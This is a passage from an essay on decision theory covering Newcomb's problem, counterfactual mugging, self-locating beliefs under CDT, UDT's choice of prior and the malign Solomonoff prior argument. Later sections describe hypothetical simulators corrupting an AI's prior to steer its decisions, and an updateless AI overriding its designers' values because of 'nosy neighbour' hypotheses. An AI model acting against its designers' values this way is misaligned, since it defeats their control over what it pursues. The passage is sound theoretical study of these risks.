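These effects are the same whatever the other chooser does, so by CDT, taking one box is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. Judged beforehand, the one-box policy is better by $999,000. Neal explains that this is twice as much because there are two choosers in this situation, and each accounts for half of the gain.

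*Outside the Box*, a popular FQxI article on the paradox, advises always assuming that you are the simulation. Under CDT, a much weaker assumption is enough to justify taking one box. With these prizes, your probability of being the simulation only has to be above 1 in 1,001.

### Counterfactual mugging with a simulation

Suppose that when the coin lands heads, Omega simulates the agent, tells the simulation that the coin landed tails, and asks it for $100. If the simulation pays, Omega gives the real agent $10,000. When the coin lands tails, Omega asks the real agent for $100. An agent that hears "tails" is then equally likely to be the real agent or the simulation. Under CDT, paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, the same as the ex ante value of the paying policy.

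In this version Omega lies to the simulation about the coin, whereas Nesov's Omega is perfectly honest. If Omega's honesty extends to the minds it simulates, an agent that hears "tails" knows that the coin landed tails. It can't be a simulation whose payment would earn $10,000, so paying is again worth −$100.

The argument therefore supports paying only if Omega's word is less reliable than Nesov stipulates. In that case, even someone who cares only about the real world, as DiGiovanni does, has a reason to pay, because the coin may really have landed heads.

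### What the simulation must care about

A simulated agent gains nothing for itself by paying or by taking one box, and the predictor will probably switch it off soon afterwards. It has a reason to do either only if it cares about the real agent's winnings, and Aaronson assumes that it does. Neal considers a simulated participant that doesn't care, and agrees that it should choose as though it were real. Under CDT it then takes both boxes, and by the same reasoning refuses to pay Omega.

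If the agent has even odds of being the simulation, it needs to care only slightly about its real counterpart for taking one box or paying Omega to be the better choice. Taking one box is better if it values a dollar for its counterpart at more than a tenth of a cent of its own money, and paying Omega is better if it values that dollar at more than one cent.

Neal doubts that someone can coherently care only about "me" and not about people who closely resemble them. A person changes from minute to minute, he argues, so such an egoist would have no reason to care about their own future. But an egoist can care about the people they will become without caring about everyone who resembles them. The simulation will never become the real participant. The two are more like Hedden's duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco, who share a past but have separate futures.

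An egoist of this kind faces the original conflict again. Before the predictor scans them, they want both successors to take one box, since one successor will then be rich. Afterwards, each successor cares only about itself and takes both boxes.

### Counting copies

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) investigate how far this approach extends. They look for self-locating beliefs (beliefs about who, where or when one is within a world) that would lead a CDT agent to the ex ante optimal policy. They define that policy evidentially, as the one with the highest expected utility conditional on the agent following it.

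One of their examples is a predictor that is 75% accurate. It tosses a coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box at random, and on tails, it simulates the participant and fills the box accordingly. The participant faces the choice once after heads and twice after tails. Some philosophers, called halfers, say that heads and tails remain equally likely, so the participant has a 1/4 chance of being the simulation. Thirders count the expected number of choosers in each position and put the chance at 1/3.

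Both methods favour taking one box with the usual prizes, but they can disagree when the prizes are closer together. Suppose the opaque box holds $2,500 when full. Ex ante, taking one box is worth $1,875 and taking both is worth $1,625. CDT favours one box by about $167 using the thirder's probabilities, but favours both boxes by $125 using the halfer's.

Cooper and colleagues therefore start from the thirder's method. Generalised Thirding assigns each position s the probability

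- P(s | π) = E[#(s) | π] / Σ_s′ E[#(s′) | π]

where π is the agent's policy and #(s) is the number of times someone is in position s. In 1997 the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had proved a result for problems in which the only things that depend on the agent's policy are exact copies of the agent. In those problems, every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable for a CDT agent with these beliefs. A policy is ratifiable if an agent that expects to follow it sees no act with better causal consequences.

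### The twins

Other people's choices may be related to the agent's in more complicated ways. In Cooper and colleagues' main example, Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora have robbed a bank. Each can cooperate, by refusing to testify against the other, or defect. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories, and she wakes twice to make the choice. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if they both cooperate, and 2 if she defects, whatever Theodora does.

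Dorothea may randomise. If she cooperates with probability p, she thinks Theodora will cooperate on each awakening with probability F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Her ex ante value is therefore 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)².

No one is really simulating Dorothea, but she can model Theodora as though someone were. The formula for F(p) is exactly what would result if, on each awakening, Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea, did what the majority did with probability 5/6, and did the opposite otherwise. That makes six simulations and one Dorothea, so Dorothea gives probability 6/7 to being a simulation. She then works out the causal effect of cooperating:

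- If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Cooperating then raises the chance that Theodora cooperates on that awakening from 1/6 to 5/6. This helps only if Theodora also cooperates on her other awakening, so the expected gain is 3 × F(p) × (2/3) × 2p(1 − p) = 4F(p)p(1 − p).
- If she is Dorothea, cooperating loses her 2.

The net value of cooperating is (6/7) × 4F(p)p(1 − p) − (1/7) × 2. A policy that mixes the two acts is ratifiable only where this value is zero, at p ≈ 0.36 and p ≈ 0.88.

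| Probability of cooperating | Ex ante value | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| 0.36 | 1.68 | Yes |
| 0.88 | 2.19 | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

The best policy is ratifiable, but so is the worst, at 0.36.

### Generalised Generalised Thirding

This method doesn't work for every relation between the twins. In a second version, Dorothea takes medication that makes her choose at random with probability 0.2, so she actually cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. She thinks this is also the probability that Theodora cooperates on both awakenings. Theodora must then cooperate on each awakening with probability √(0.8p + 0.1), and no fixed number of simulations can reproduce this square root.

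Cooper and colleagues use "dependant" for anything whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy, and "dependence function" for the rule relating the two. They prove results for three ways of modelling dependants as simulators, and for Generalised Generalised Thirding (GGT), a method that needs no simulations.

| Method | What the dependence function must be | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of simulations | A polynomial that can be written without negative coefficients | Every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable |
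| More and more simulations, approximating the function | Continuous | Some sequence of ratifiable policies for the approximations approaches the ex ante optimal ones |
| Simulations that match only the effects of small changes in policy | Differentiable | Every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable |
| GGT | Differentiable | Every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable |

GGT is based on how a dependant's behaviour responds when the agent's policy changes slightly. Suppose the agent's policy π moves a small fraction ε of the way towards another policy π′. For each dependant j, GGT uses a weight ρ_j and a response τ_j(a) to each act a, chosen so that, for small ε:

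- F_j(π + ε(π′ − π)) ≈ F_j(π) + ε ρ_j (Σ_a π′(a) τ_j(a) − F_j(π))

As the agent's policy moves towards act a, dependant j's policy moves towards τ_j(a) at ρ_j times the rate. GGT then multiplies the expected count for each position in the thirder's formula by the weight of the dependant who acts there. An agent that supposes it is dependant j treats choosing a as making that dependant follow τ_j(a).

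In the second version of the twins' problem, Cooper and colleagues give the medicated Dorothea a weight of 0.8 and Theodora a weight of 2. Theodora acts twice, so Dorothea gives probability 4/4.8 = 5/6 to being Theodora and 1/6 to being Dorothea. If she is Theodora, cooperating raises the chance that Theodora cooperates both times by 0.2, which is worth 0.6. If she is Dorothea, cooperating loses her 2. Her expected gain from cooperating is (5/6) × 0.6 − (1/6) × 2 = 1/6, whatever p is. She therefore always cooperates, which is also the ex ante optimal policy.

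The proof for GGT, like those for fixed and local simulations, shows that a policy is ratifiable exactly when the slope of the ex ante value is zero or negative in the direction of every act. An optimal policy always meets this condition, because if the slope were positive, a small shift would improve the policy. But the slope is also zero at the bottom of a curve, so Dorothea's worst policy in the first version, at 0.36, is ratifiable too.

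GGT's probabilities are hard to regard as beliefs about where one is. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that each problem allows infinitely many choices of weights. When they solve the second version with local simulations, Dorothea's probability of being Theodora is 2/3 instead of 5/6, and nothing she could observe would favour one number over the other. The method starts from the dependence function and finds probabilities under which CDT accepts the best policy, so it doesn't give her independent evidence that she might be her twin.

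### Good policies that the agent may not choose

Even when the predictor runs simulations, the argument may not lead a CDT agent to the best policy. Neal imagines a predictor that runs three simulations and predicts the majority choice. He shows that the participant does best to take one box with probability 0.99983, which earns eight cents more on average than always taking one box. If every version of the participant randomises this way, none of them has a reason to change.

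But suppose you expect every version of you to take both boxes. Switching to one box won't change the majority if you are one of the simulations, and it will lose you $1,000 if you are the real participant. Under CDT, you should therefore take both boxes, and if every version of you reasons this way, the real participant gets $1,000 instead of about $1,000,000. Self-locating uncertainty allows a CDT agent to follow the profitable plan if it already expects to, but doesn't give it that expectation. An updateless agent avoids the problem by choosing one policy for all its versions.

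The results of Cooper and colleagues also fail if a dependant's behaviour can jump when the agent's policy changes very slightly. For some problems of this kind, no reasonable theory of self-locating beliefs makes the best policy ratifiable. By "reasonable" they mean, roughly, that the agent gives some probability to being each exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being in a position that never arises.

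The results also require that the agent and its copies can randomise independently. Suppose a predictor charges $1 to open either of two boxes, and has put $3 in whichever box a simulation of the agent did not take. An agent that picks a box at random gains $0.50 on average if its simulation picks independently. If the two always make the same random choice, they take the same box and the real agent loses $1, so the best policy is to take neither. But a CDT agent with any probability of being real will take a box, because it holds the simulation's choice fixed and expects to profit from taking a box the simulation probably didn't take.

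This view could matter for software. Neal points out that a predictor could copy an AI system exactly and run the copy in the same artificial surroundings. If the predictor also copied the state of the random-number generator, the original and the copy would make identical "random" choices.

### Predictors that don't simulate anyone

A reader of Aaronson's post objected that a predictor only needs to forecast which box you take, a choice that might involve only a small part of your brain. Aaronson replied that you could base the choice on any memory or feeling you liked, which is true, though most people don't. The same reader joked that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether you knew and accepted it.

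Neal describes a predictor who achieves 80% accuracy in a town of Norwegians and Italians, perhaps by using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. This kind of prediction doesn't simulate anyone, so nobody in the town needs to wonder whether they are themselves the prediction. Neal accepts CDT's recommendation to take both boxes in this case, although the evidential expected value is $800,000 for taking one box and $201,000 for taking both. He thinks the possibility of simulation explains why taking one box seems so attractive when the predictor is almost perfect, but doesn't justify following the ex ante plan in general.

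Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything certain to act as it does, even if no one is simulating the agent. GGT goes further, requiring only a smooth relation, causal or not, between the agent's policy and the prediction. This makes it hard to say what the agent should not identify with. Suppose smoking is harmless but remains evidence of the cancer-causing lesion even after the agent has considered everything it knows about itself. By the same method, the agent should give some probability to being the lesion, and so may give up smoking. Most defenders of CDT would consider that a mistake. GGT can cover all these cases only by letting evidential dependence determine what the agent treats itself as causing.

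### Evidence that a simulation would lack

The argument can still hold when the participant sees the money. With the transparent boxes, a predictor that works by simulation must show the simulated participant a full box to find out what they would do, so someone who sees the million may be the simulation. If they expect to take both boxes and the predictor is perfect, they can be sure they are the simulation, because the real participant would see an empty box. Under CDT, they should then take one box.

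The real participant can take both boxes after receiving evidence that the simulation did not. Suppose a friend telephones after the prediction with news that the predictor could not have foreseen, and the participant knows that the simulation received no such call. If the simulation took one box, the real participant gets $1,001,000 by taking both. This doesn't conflict with the ex ante plan, because the best policy was always to take one box without the call and both boxes with it.

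The difficulty arises when someone's behaviour depends on the agent's even though their evidence differs. Cooper and colleagues mention twins in a prisoner's dilemma who wear differently coloured shoes. Each can see from her shoes which twin she is, so a CDT agent with ordinary self-locating beliefs defects, even if both twins reason alike and would do better by cooperating. To avoid this, Cooper and colleagues let an agent give some probability to being someone whose observations differ from its own. A twin looking at her red shoes would then have to reason as though she might be the one in blue, and her probabilities would no longer describe what she could be mistaken about.

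An agent that takes one box because it may be a simulation is not bound by a precommitment. It acts on its present evidence and aims, and would take both boxes if it learned for certain that it was real. A CDT agent that expects to meet a predictor who reads faces or studies records still has reason to buy a device that forces it to take one box. Even a predictor that runs three simulations gives the agent some reason to commit before the scan, because every copy would inherit the commitment and could expect the others to keep it.

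## Which prior a commitment answers to, and what it can say about the agent's makers

An agent that meets Omega without having committed to anything can still ask what it would have committed to. The answer depends on how much of its present knowledge it sets aside. A UDT agent ranks policies by its prior, but in counterfactual mugging it is told only that the coin landed tails. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) points out that people who apply UDT to this story first have to construct a prior in which heads and tails are equally likely. The story doesn't explain how the agent got that prior.

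### How far back to go

The agent could use the prior it had just before the coin toss, setting aside only the result and what Omega told it. It could use the prior it had when it began to exist. Or it could set aside everything it has learned from experience and keep only logic and a general rule for assigning probabilities, which is close to what Meacham recommends.

If Omega tossed the coin this morning, the agent pays whichever of these priors it chooses, provided that nothing else in the prior interferes. The choice matters when the toss is older than the agent. Benja Fallenstein, who wrote *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* with Soares, describes an Omega that tossed its coin a million years before asking you to pay. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have made the sky green, but everyone alive has always seen a blue sky. Fallenstein argued in 2010 that you should refuse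 to pay, because you would not have gained at any time in your life by turning yourself into someone who pays. Judged from before the toss, however, paying is as good a policy as it is when the coin was tossed this morning.

A reader of one of Fallenstein's later posts suggested that knowing the colour of the sky makes no difference until you know what it implies. Before Omega explained the game, you had no reason to think blue was the losing colour. If you set aside the explanation but still take into account that the sky is blue, blue could as easily have been the winning colour, and paying looks profitable again.

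The moment an agent began to exist is also hard to identify. A newborn baby has never seen the sky, but it can't yet rank policies. A program may start with an encyclopaedia in its memory, in which case it has in effect already updated on much of what humans know.

Going further back may also change what the agent wants. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai notes that nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain, so selfishness needs another explanation. Perhaps a person starts out caring about everyone and, with each observation, stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same one. That person could freeze their current values, or regard the changes as mistakes and undo them. But if they went back to before their first observation, they would no longer be selfish. An agent that sets aside all its experience therefore can't simply ask which policy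 would have been best for itself.

In a comment on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, Dai imagines a person whose conscious mind could decide at any time to become updateless. The natural prior for that person is the one they hold when they make the change. This avoids reconstructing an infant's beliefs, but it doesn't help someone who hasn't made the change and is already facing Omega.

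### When the agent's existence depends on its policy

Suppose a maker creates an agent only if it predicts that the agent will later give up 10 units of value from a life worth 100. Never existing is worth 0, and the maker's predictions are right 99% of the time.

| Policy | Chance that the maker creates the agent | Value of the agent's life | Value before the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 99% | 90 | 89.1 |
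| Refuse | 1% | 100 | 1 |

An agent that updates on the fact that it exists compares 90 with 100 and refuses. If the maker is 99% accurate, an agent that doesn't update on existing compares 89.1 with 1 and pays. By the prior, paying is the better policy whenever the maker is right more than 10/19 (about 53%) of the time. At 99% accuracy, the agent should be willing to give up almost 99 of the 100.

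The case resembles the transparent boxes, except that the agent could never have bound itself in time, because the maker decided before the agent existed. A commenter on *EDT with updating double counts* notes that excluding worlds in which one doesn't exist makes no difference to behaviour in normal situations. That may be why people seldom notice that they do it.

HonoreDB's *You're in Newcomb's Box* (2011) tells a version of the story in which you may take one or both of two boxes, each holding $100, but you exist only because a god called Prometheus expected you to take just one. One reader proposed a harsher version, in which Prometheus created only people he expected to choose horrible self-mutilation over a million dollars, and said they would still take the million.

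HonoreDB then replaces Prometheus with evolution. You exist because your ancestors had children, so it seems that anyone who would pay Prometheus should also try to have as many descendants as possible, even by cheating or violence. HonoreDB finds this conclusion repugnant and asks readers to refute it.

Several readers replied that evolution doesn't model anyone. It preserves genes that have already spread, and staying childless doesn't make your own birth less likely. Another reader accepted that you might match your parents' choice 95% of the time, but said your existence already shows what they chose. Someone answered that the same reasoning would lead you to take both transparent boxes, which is true, because it updates on the fact that you exist.

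The point about modelling is a better reply because it doesn't depend on updating. An agent's policy bears on its makers' behaviour only if they anticipated the policy or reasoned in a similar way. Your ancestors had children without having heard HonoreDB's argument, so your response to it has little connection with what they did. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz avoids this problem in his example of the miserable father by stipulating that the man and his father faced the same choice and followed the same theory.

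The table below compares the three starting points.

| Case | Just before the toss or prediction | When the agent began to exist | No empirical knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega tossed the coin this morning | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| Omega tossed the coin a million years ago | Pay | Refuse, if the agent knows the sky's colour and what it implies | Pay |
| The maker creates only agents it expects to pay | Pay | Refuse | Pay |

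### Fallenstein's case against updating on existence

Fallenstein later decided that you should pay even the Omega that tossed its coin a million years ago. Part of the reason involves what Fallenstein calls l-zombies (logical zombies), people who are mathematically possible but never physically exist. If the coin had landed the other way, nobody would have grown up under a blue sky, and you would be an l-zombie. Omega might still predict what you would do, without creating or simulating you, and act on the prediction. The l-zombie would reason exactly as you do, so if you conclude "I am conscious, so I exist, so the coin landed this way", it would too, and its mistake would have real effects through Omega's prediction.

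In another of Fallenstein's cases, Omega reports that a coin with a 1-in-1,000 chance of heads has landed heads. It lets you choose whether it creates a friendly AI or destroys humanity. Had the coin landed tails, Omega would have created the friendly AI if it predicted that you would choose destruction on heads, and otherwise would have destroyed humanity. A policy of choosing destruction saves humanity with probability 99.9%, compared with 0.1% for the opposite policy. Fallenstein would choose destruction and thinks it is right to feel deeply sad about it.

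One reader replied that what "really exists" may be partly a matter of preference. If you don't care what happens in worlds where you don't physically exist, you and the l-zombie want different things, and the mugging is a conflict between two parties who might bargain. If you do care about those worlds, it is unclear why your existence should matter to the decision. This seems right, and it means l-zombies won't persuade someone like DiGiovanni, who cares only about the real world. The l-zombie's decision has effects only if the coin landed the other way, and he has ruled that out.

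Fallenstein also argues that updating can lead to absurd decisions when a choice affects whether the chooser is there to make it. Suppose Omega wakes you in 2100 and hands you a box with a button that will hurt you if you press it. Omega gives you the box only if humanity has flourished and it predicted that you would press, or if humanity has died out and it predicted that you wouldn't. Beforehand, flourishing and extinction were equally likely, and Omega's predictions are 99% accurate.

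If your policy is to press, holding the box makes it 99% likely that humanity has flourished, compared with only 1% if your policy is not to press. An agent that evaluates each policy by the probabilities it would have after receiving the box will press, as though its pain could rescue everyone else. But humanity had a 50% chance of flourishing under either policy, and pressing only adds pain, so an updateless agent doesn't press.

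This is a good objection to combining updating with EDT, and it has the same form as the case in which a message about a scandal leads an EDT agent to pay $100 million. But it isn't an objection to updating itself, because a CDT agent that updates on holding the box gives humanity's survival the same probability whichever act it considers, so it doesn't press the button.

Fallenstein also considers a rule that mimics updating by assigning zero value to any world in which the version of the agent making the decision doesn't exist. An agent following this rule still presses the button. The rule has another defect when an agent can influence whether it comes into existence. Adding the same amount to the utility of every outcome normally doesn't affect a decision, because only the differences matter. Under this rule, it can reverse the decision, because the agent brings itself into existence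 only if the resulting world is worth more than zero.

In a reply to Fallenstein, Dai raised the possibility of caring less about worlds where one doesn't exist, without ignoring them altogether. Suppose the agent gives the other branch of Omega's coin a weight w between 0 and 1. In the usual game, it pays if w × $10,000 is more than $100, so a weight just above 1% is enough. If Omega offers only $101 for heads, a fully updateless agent still pays, but an agent with a weight below about 99% refuses. This fits the common feeling that the size of the prize should matter. Dai didn't argue for any particular weight.

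### Lizard world

An agent that sets aside all its experience has to give some probability to a very wide range of worlds. Demski argues that this makes UDT's advice hard to predict. He imagines a world of powerful lizards who value updateful behaviour for its own sake and greatly reward anyone whose policy is to do what an updateful theory recommends, even on Earth.

Let q be the prior probability of Lizard World and R the reward the lizards pay to someone who would refuse Omega on Earth. The refusing policy gains qR in expectation. The paying policy gains at most $4,950, and slightly less if Omega's game can't take place in Lizard World. So a UDT agent refuses to pay Omega whenever qR exceeds $4,950. If the reward is $5 billion, a probability of one in a million is enough, since qR is then $5,000.

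Suppose the agent spends fifty years on Earth and finds overwhelming evidence that it isn't in Lizard World. This doesn't change the calculation, because q is the prior probability, and a UDT agent doesn't lower it in response to evidence. The lizards' offer is a kind of counterfactual mugging, in which the agent gives something up in the world it inhabits for a reward in a world it has ruled out. An agent that accepts Omega's offer for updateless reasons has to consider the lizards' offer for the same reasons.

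Dai asked whether this was a special problem for UDT, since an updateful agent might also go without apples all its life if it believed in a god who never intervenes on Earth but rewards people after death for not eating them. Demski replied that evidence can lower the probability an updateful agent gives to imaginary heavens and hells, a preference for simple hypotheses can penalise them from the start, and designers can correct the agent's estimates of what its acts are worth. Suppose the agent gives the apple god a one-in-a-million chance of existing, with a reward worth $5 billion if it does. Evidence that is 1,000 times likelier if there is no such god would lower the expected reward from $5,000 to about $5. Equally strong evidence against the lizards would leave a UDT agent's figure at $5,000.

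Demski's contrast is weaker for Dai's example, because the hypothesis of a god who never intervenes on Earth predicts the same observations as the hypothesis of no god. Both kinds of agent therefore have to rely on giving that god a low prior probability. They differ over hypotheses that evidence has refuted, which only a UDT agent must keep taking into account.

Another reader objected that there may be anti-lizard worlds that punish whatever the lizards reward. The two cancel if they are equally probable and the stakes are equal. Demski conceded that he had overstated the problem, but he doubts that everything cancels. Exact balance would be a remarkable coincidence, and when the stakes are high, a slight imbalance can change the decision. With rewards and punishments of $1 trillion, a UDT agent refuses to pay Omega if lizards are more probable than anti-lizards by one in 200 million. An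 upper limit on utility would reduce the problem, since no reward could be large enough to outweigh a very small probability.

### Letting old possibilities fade

Demski suggests that an agent might move its starting point forward as it learns. Under a principle he calls Eventual Learning, the agent applies UDT at each time t with the beliefs it would have had after updating on everything up to an earlier time f(t). Because f(t) keeps advancing, the agent eventually updates on any given fact, including the absence of lizards. He doesn't firmly endorse the principle, but uses it to show that people who say UDT solves a decision problem are assuming that the agent has learned which problem it faces.

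Eventual Learning also differs from UDT when Omega repeats its request. Suppose Omega asks for $100 every week forever, always based on the same coin toss, and would have paid $10,000 for each week if the coin had landed heads. Under the usual assumptions, a UDT agent pays every time because the calculation never changes. An agent that follows Eventual Learning pays for a while and then stops. Demski thinks many people would feel foolish paying by the hundredth week. Several readers were content to keep paying, and Demski came to consider the lizard example more persuasive.

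Demski also sketches a way to justify paying only some of the time, by treating the two results of the toss as parties to a bargain. Suppose the agent has $500 and pays k of the five times Omega asks. It ends up with $500 − $100k if the coin landed tails and $500 + $10,000k if it landed heads. John Nash's standard bargaining rule maximises the product of the two parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. Demski sets that no-deal amount at zero.

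| Times paid | Money on tails | Money on heads | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6,100,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

The agent pays twice, whereas an agent that maximises expected money pays all five times. The same approach might limit how much the agent concedes to the lizards, who want a lot and offer nothing to anyone on Earth. But as Demski admits, an agent in the tails world gets nothing for paying Omega, so it has no reason to enter the bargain unless the bargain also covers other matters.

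### Nosy neighbours

Another response to the lizards is to choose a narrower prior. If people were building an updateless AI, they could give it exactly their own prior, so that it made no sacrifices for worlds they don't believe in. But nobody can write down their own prior. The AI would have to find out what its designers' prior is, and presumably they would want it to act on what it found.

Ordinary UDT can handle some learning of this kind. Suppose an AI doesn't know whether its designers value puppies or rainbows, gives each a probability of 0.5, and will find out before it acts. Filling the universe with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows, and anything else is worth 0. The best policy is to make whichever they turn out to value, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 100 = 95.

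This calculation assumes that each hypothesis about values assigns value only to what happens in the world where it is true. Demski calls a hypothesis a "nosy neighbour" if it also assigns value to what happens in other possible worlds. Suppose that under the puppy hypothesis, puppies are worth just as much in the world where the designers value rainbows as in the world where they value puppies, and that under the rainbow hypothesis, rainbows are likewise worth the same in both worlds.

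| Policy | Value without nosy neighbours | Value with nosy neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Make whichever the designers value | 95 | 95 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whichever they don't value | 0 | 95 |

With nosy neighbours, the AI makes rainbows even after learning that its designers wanted puppies. A similar problem can arise when an AI tries to learn which prior is correct.

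A reader asked what it could mean to value paperclips even in the world where one values staples. Demski suggested that someone might want paperclips to exist even in a world where their counterpart prefers staples. Such values could also concern mathematical facts, including facts about what a simulation of another world would contain. He added that his argument holds even if these hypotheses are nonsense, because a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense that is hard to remove without learning.

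As with the lizards, opposite hypotheses may not cancel. Even if they do, two nosy hypotheses with equal probability and equal stakes leave the AI indifferent between puppies and rainbows, so it has no reason to act on what it learned. In this example, rainbows are worth slightly more, so the AI chooses them whatever it learns.

### Reasoners inside the prior

Demski's lizards are an arbitrary invention, so one might expect a prior that favours simple hypotheses to give them very little weight. The standard mathematical version is the Solomonoff prior, which treats every computer program that prints a string of symbols as a hypothesis about where the string came from. A program n bits long has a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability of a string is the total weight of the programs that print it.

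The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that intelligent beings inside some of these programs could influence the prior's predictions. Mark Xu sets out the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. A very short program can generate an entire universe if the universe's physical laws are simple enough. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. He guesses that it would take about 16 bytes, with a range of 10 to 1,000, to specify the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a way of reading output from one cell.

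The inhabitants of such a universe could work out that somebody in another universe might be using the Solomonoff prior, and that the prior treats the history of a certain cell as a prediction. They could then simulate the other universe and make the cell match what people there observe. Their program would keep its weight as long as it predicted correctly. When the person using the prior faced an important decision, the simulators could switch to whatever prediction would lead that person to act as the simulators wished.

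Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then deviates doesn't have to be longer than one that only predicts correctly, because the deviation isn't written into it. The program contains only simple physical laws and a starting pattern, and the beings who evolve in the universe it simulates choose the strategy themselves. The program doesn't have to be simple in absolute terms, only about as simple as the others that predict equally well.

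Xu argues that opposing influences may not cancel, because prior weight falls so steeply with description length that one simple universe may have most of the influence over a given decision. Even if 100 universes had equal influence and different aims, each could intervene with a 1% chance instead of cancelling out the others.

Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist who works on the theory of ideal learning agents, used to reject this argument. He thought that if a sound method of prediction gives serious weight to the possibility that we live in a simulation, then we should too, and this doesn't involve an attack by anyone. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) explains why he now takes the argument more seriously. The Solomonoff prior doesn't favour hypotheses on which some physical device is doing the predicting. For example, it doesn't favour a robot's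 camera over the inside of a star as the source of a stream of observations. The prior therefore leaves out something people know, which is that whatever makes predictions about their universe is part of it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study related failures in AIXI, an idealised agent that plans using this kind of prior.

This omission matters because a hypothesis has to specify which part of its universe the observations come from. Dai compared the real planet with a simulation of it run by a civilisation elsewhere, assuming that both universes have the same physical laws. If K is the length of the shortest program that specifies something, the totals are:

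- Real planet: K(laws) + K(our universe's starting conditions) + K(location of our planet)
- Simulation: K(laws) + K(their universe's starting conditions) + K(location of the simulation)

Neither total is obviously larger. If the civilisation runs a trillion simulations, each about as simple to specify as the real planet, their combined weight is far greater than the real planet's. Dai's comparison also assumes that civilisations fairly often go on to run such simulations. Wyeth adds that the simulators have another advantage because they care only about places where someone makes decisions, which picks out inhabited planets. A description of the real universe must also specify that the observations come from a living thing or a robot.

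Evidence only partly protects an updateful agent from simulators. As long as no simulator interferes, a simulation predicts the same observations as the real world. Each time an important moment passes without interference, the agent can give less weight to simulations in which the simulators would have acted by then. But Dai notes that the simulators can abandon each simulation soon after interfering and start a new one from the present. Wyeth replies that they can target only moments with short descriptions, and there are few of those. Of the first million moments, for example, at most 2,047 can have a description of 10 bits or fewer. The danger should therefore fade, though perhaps very slowly. An updateless agent lacks even this protection, because it never reduces the weight of simulations in which the expected interference didn't happen.

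Wyeth lists many other conditions the argument depends on. The simulators' universe must be simple and must produce intelligent life fairly early, since specifying a very late time takes extra information. The simulators must have enormous computing power and care about influencing other universes. They may have to coordinate with rival simulators about whom they can hardly reason. The people they influence must also be able to infer something about what the simulators want. Wyeth guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign" in practice, though he doesn't find the argument logically flawed. Nobody can run the full Solomonoff prior, and it isn't clear whether the argument applies to the approximations a real machine would use.

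One reader proposed treating the simulators like blackmailers. If an agent wouldn't change its behaviour in response to their interference, they would have no reason to interfere. Another reader replied that an agent needs beliefs to recognise that it is in this situation, and those beliefs come from the prior. If the prior is corrupted, the simulators' predictions look to the agent like ordinary beliefs about what will happen next, so it may not know that there is a blackmailer to refuse.

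### Updating on computations but not on observations

An agent also gains knowledge by thinking. One proposed compromise is for the agent to update fully on the results of its own calculations but not on its observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it can still cooperate with similar agents and take only one box in the transparent Newcomb problem.

The compromise gives the wrong answer, by UDT's standards, when Omega replaces the coin with a digit of π. Suppose Omega asks the agent for $100 if a distant binary digit is 1, and pays it $10,000 if the digit is 0 and Omega predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 if asked. Before the agent calculates the digit, it gives 0 and 1 equal probability, so paying has an expected value of $4,950, as it does with the coin. Once the agent has calculated that the digit is 1, it gives no weight to the possibility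 of a 0 and refuses to pay.

Some people think this is right because, unlike the result of a coin flip, a digit of π could not have been different, so there is no coherent world in which the agent would have won. But an agent that hasn't yet calculated the digit can't tell which answer is incoherent. If it expects Omega to play this game tomorrow, it will want to bind itself today to pay. The compromise therefore fails the self-recommendation test that its supporters use against CDT. The person who proposed the compromise accepted this loss, reasoning that such games are probably rare and that the agent could sometimes use an outside commitment device.

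A critic of updateless theories answered that such a device doesn't remove the difficulty. The agent must choose its commitments before thinking much about their consequences, so it may choose badly. Other agents may also gain by remaining updateless about logic. The critic thinks all advanced agents might agree not to do this, but doesn't consider it very likely.

The critic also doubts that there is a sharp line between calculating and observing, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine, who denied that truths divide neatly into those of logic and those of experience. For example, if the agent works out the digit in its head, it updates and refuses to pay Omega. If it reads the digit off a pocket calculator, it has made an observation, so perhaps it should pay. Its decision would then depend on which device did the arithmetic. The defender of the compromise replied that one can draw the line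 at the calculations the agent performs internally, and that agents could discuss borderline cases with one another. That makes the rule definite, but it doesn't explain why the agent should pay $100 in one case and refuse in the other.

The compromise doesn't solve the Lizard World problem either. The agent may calculate exactly how much weight its prior gives to the lizards, but it learns that they don't exist by observing Earth, and it doesn't update on that evidence.

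## Commitments made with gaps in awareness or in ignorance of other agents

A UDT agent that refuses to pay Omega because of Demski's lizards has at least considered the lizards. Agents also make commitments without having thought of things that matter. Their priors give those things no weight because they don't describe them. If an agent later thinks of such a thing and sees that it would have chosen a different plan had it done so sooner, it has to decide whether the old plan still stands.

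### Thinking of something new

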